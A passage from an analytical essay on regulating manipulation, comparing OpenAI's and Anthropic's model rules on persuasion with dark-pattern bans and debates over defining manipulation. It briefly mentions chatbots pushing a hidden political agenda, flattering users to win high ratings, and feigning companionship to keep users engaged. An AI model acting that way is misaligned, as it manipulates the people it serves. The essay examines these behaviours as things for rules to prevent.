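OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Google DeepMind's document, and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for models. Under those rules, the Model Spec, a model should not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. The 2025 version lists psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as examples. The rule therefore combines a purpose, pursuing an agenda, with several methods. It fits a chatbot that quietly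 promotes its own political views better than one that has learned to flatter people because they give it high ratings, since it is doubtful that the second has an agenda.

Anthropic's rules rely more on method. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 allows them to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. A model may appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution also includes a check for hidden influence. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

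These instructions would rule out the false countdown even if it helped the customer. They would allow a frightening but accurate description of lung disease for a smoker who asked about the risks. How much emphasis on the fear is "relevant" is a matter of judgement, as it is for Sunstein and the cigarette warnings. The check for hidden influence would miss someone like Adams, who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic, but the ban on exploiting weaknesses would cover him.

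### Doing without a general definition

Several of these rules work without defining manipulation. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggested in a 2022 chapter on online manipulation that practical ethics may not need to define it either. One can say directly what is wrong with each practice: the false countdown deceives people about a price, the tiring cancellation process wastes their time, and the deletion message threatens their property. Once a regulator has established these facts, debating whether to call the practices manipulation seems to add little.

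In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), Claire Benn and Seth Lazar discuss systems that collect data on everyone and use it to shape their choices. They think complaints about what happens to each individual, including manipulation, miss much of what is troubling about these systems, and that the power the systems give to a few companies matters more. People who disagree about whether Facebook's emotion experiment was manipulation can still agree that one company should not be free to adjust the moods of hundreds of millions of people without answering to anyone.

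A ban on named features puts Barnhill's suggestion into practice. It tells companies fairly clearly what they must not do, and an official can check for a false deadline or a missing cancel button without a theory of autonomy. This clarity matters when fines are large, because a company could reasonably object to losing 6% of its turnover over a disputed judgement about whether a sad goodbye message was manipulative.

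Klenk replies that a general concept covers practices that nobody thought to list. A legislator who listed every known sales trick in 2005 would probably have included the false deadline but not a chatbot that remembers a user's divorce and says it has missed them. The AI Act's list needed new entries within about two years of the first bans taking effect. A list of old tricks is also little help to a designer working on something new, who can still ask, as Klenk does, whether a method shows people reasons.

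Lawmakers can partly address this by letting officials extend the list, but the officials then need some idea of what belongs on it. New York's attorney general may add features to the list if they simulate companionship or deceive minors. A new kind of false urgency could qualify as deceptive, but open pressure that involved neither deception nor simulated companionship could not be added, however effective it was. The power to add features therefore still depends on a general idea, though one narrower than manipulation.

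The European proposal gives officials more discretion, because its general rule against deceptive and manipulative interfaces also covers designs that are not on the blacklist. Sibony and colleagues would go further and let the Commission update the whole list of unfair practices, including offline ones. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether officials should have this power at all, since the EU treaties allow only the legislature to decide the essential elements of a law.

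Klenk's reply is a better reason to keep a general concept of manipulation than to punish people under it. A regulator could use the concept to find suspicious designs and order companies to change them, and reserve heavy fines for practices already named in law or for companies that ignore an order. The regulator would still need to ask Barnhill's direct question about what is wrong with a design, because Klenk's concept also covers soft colours and alarm clocks.
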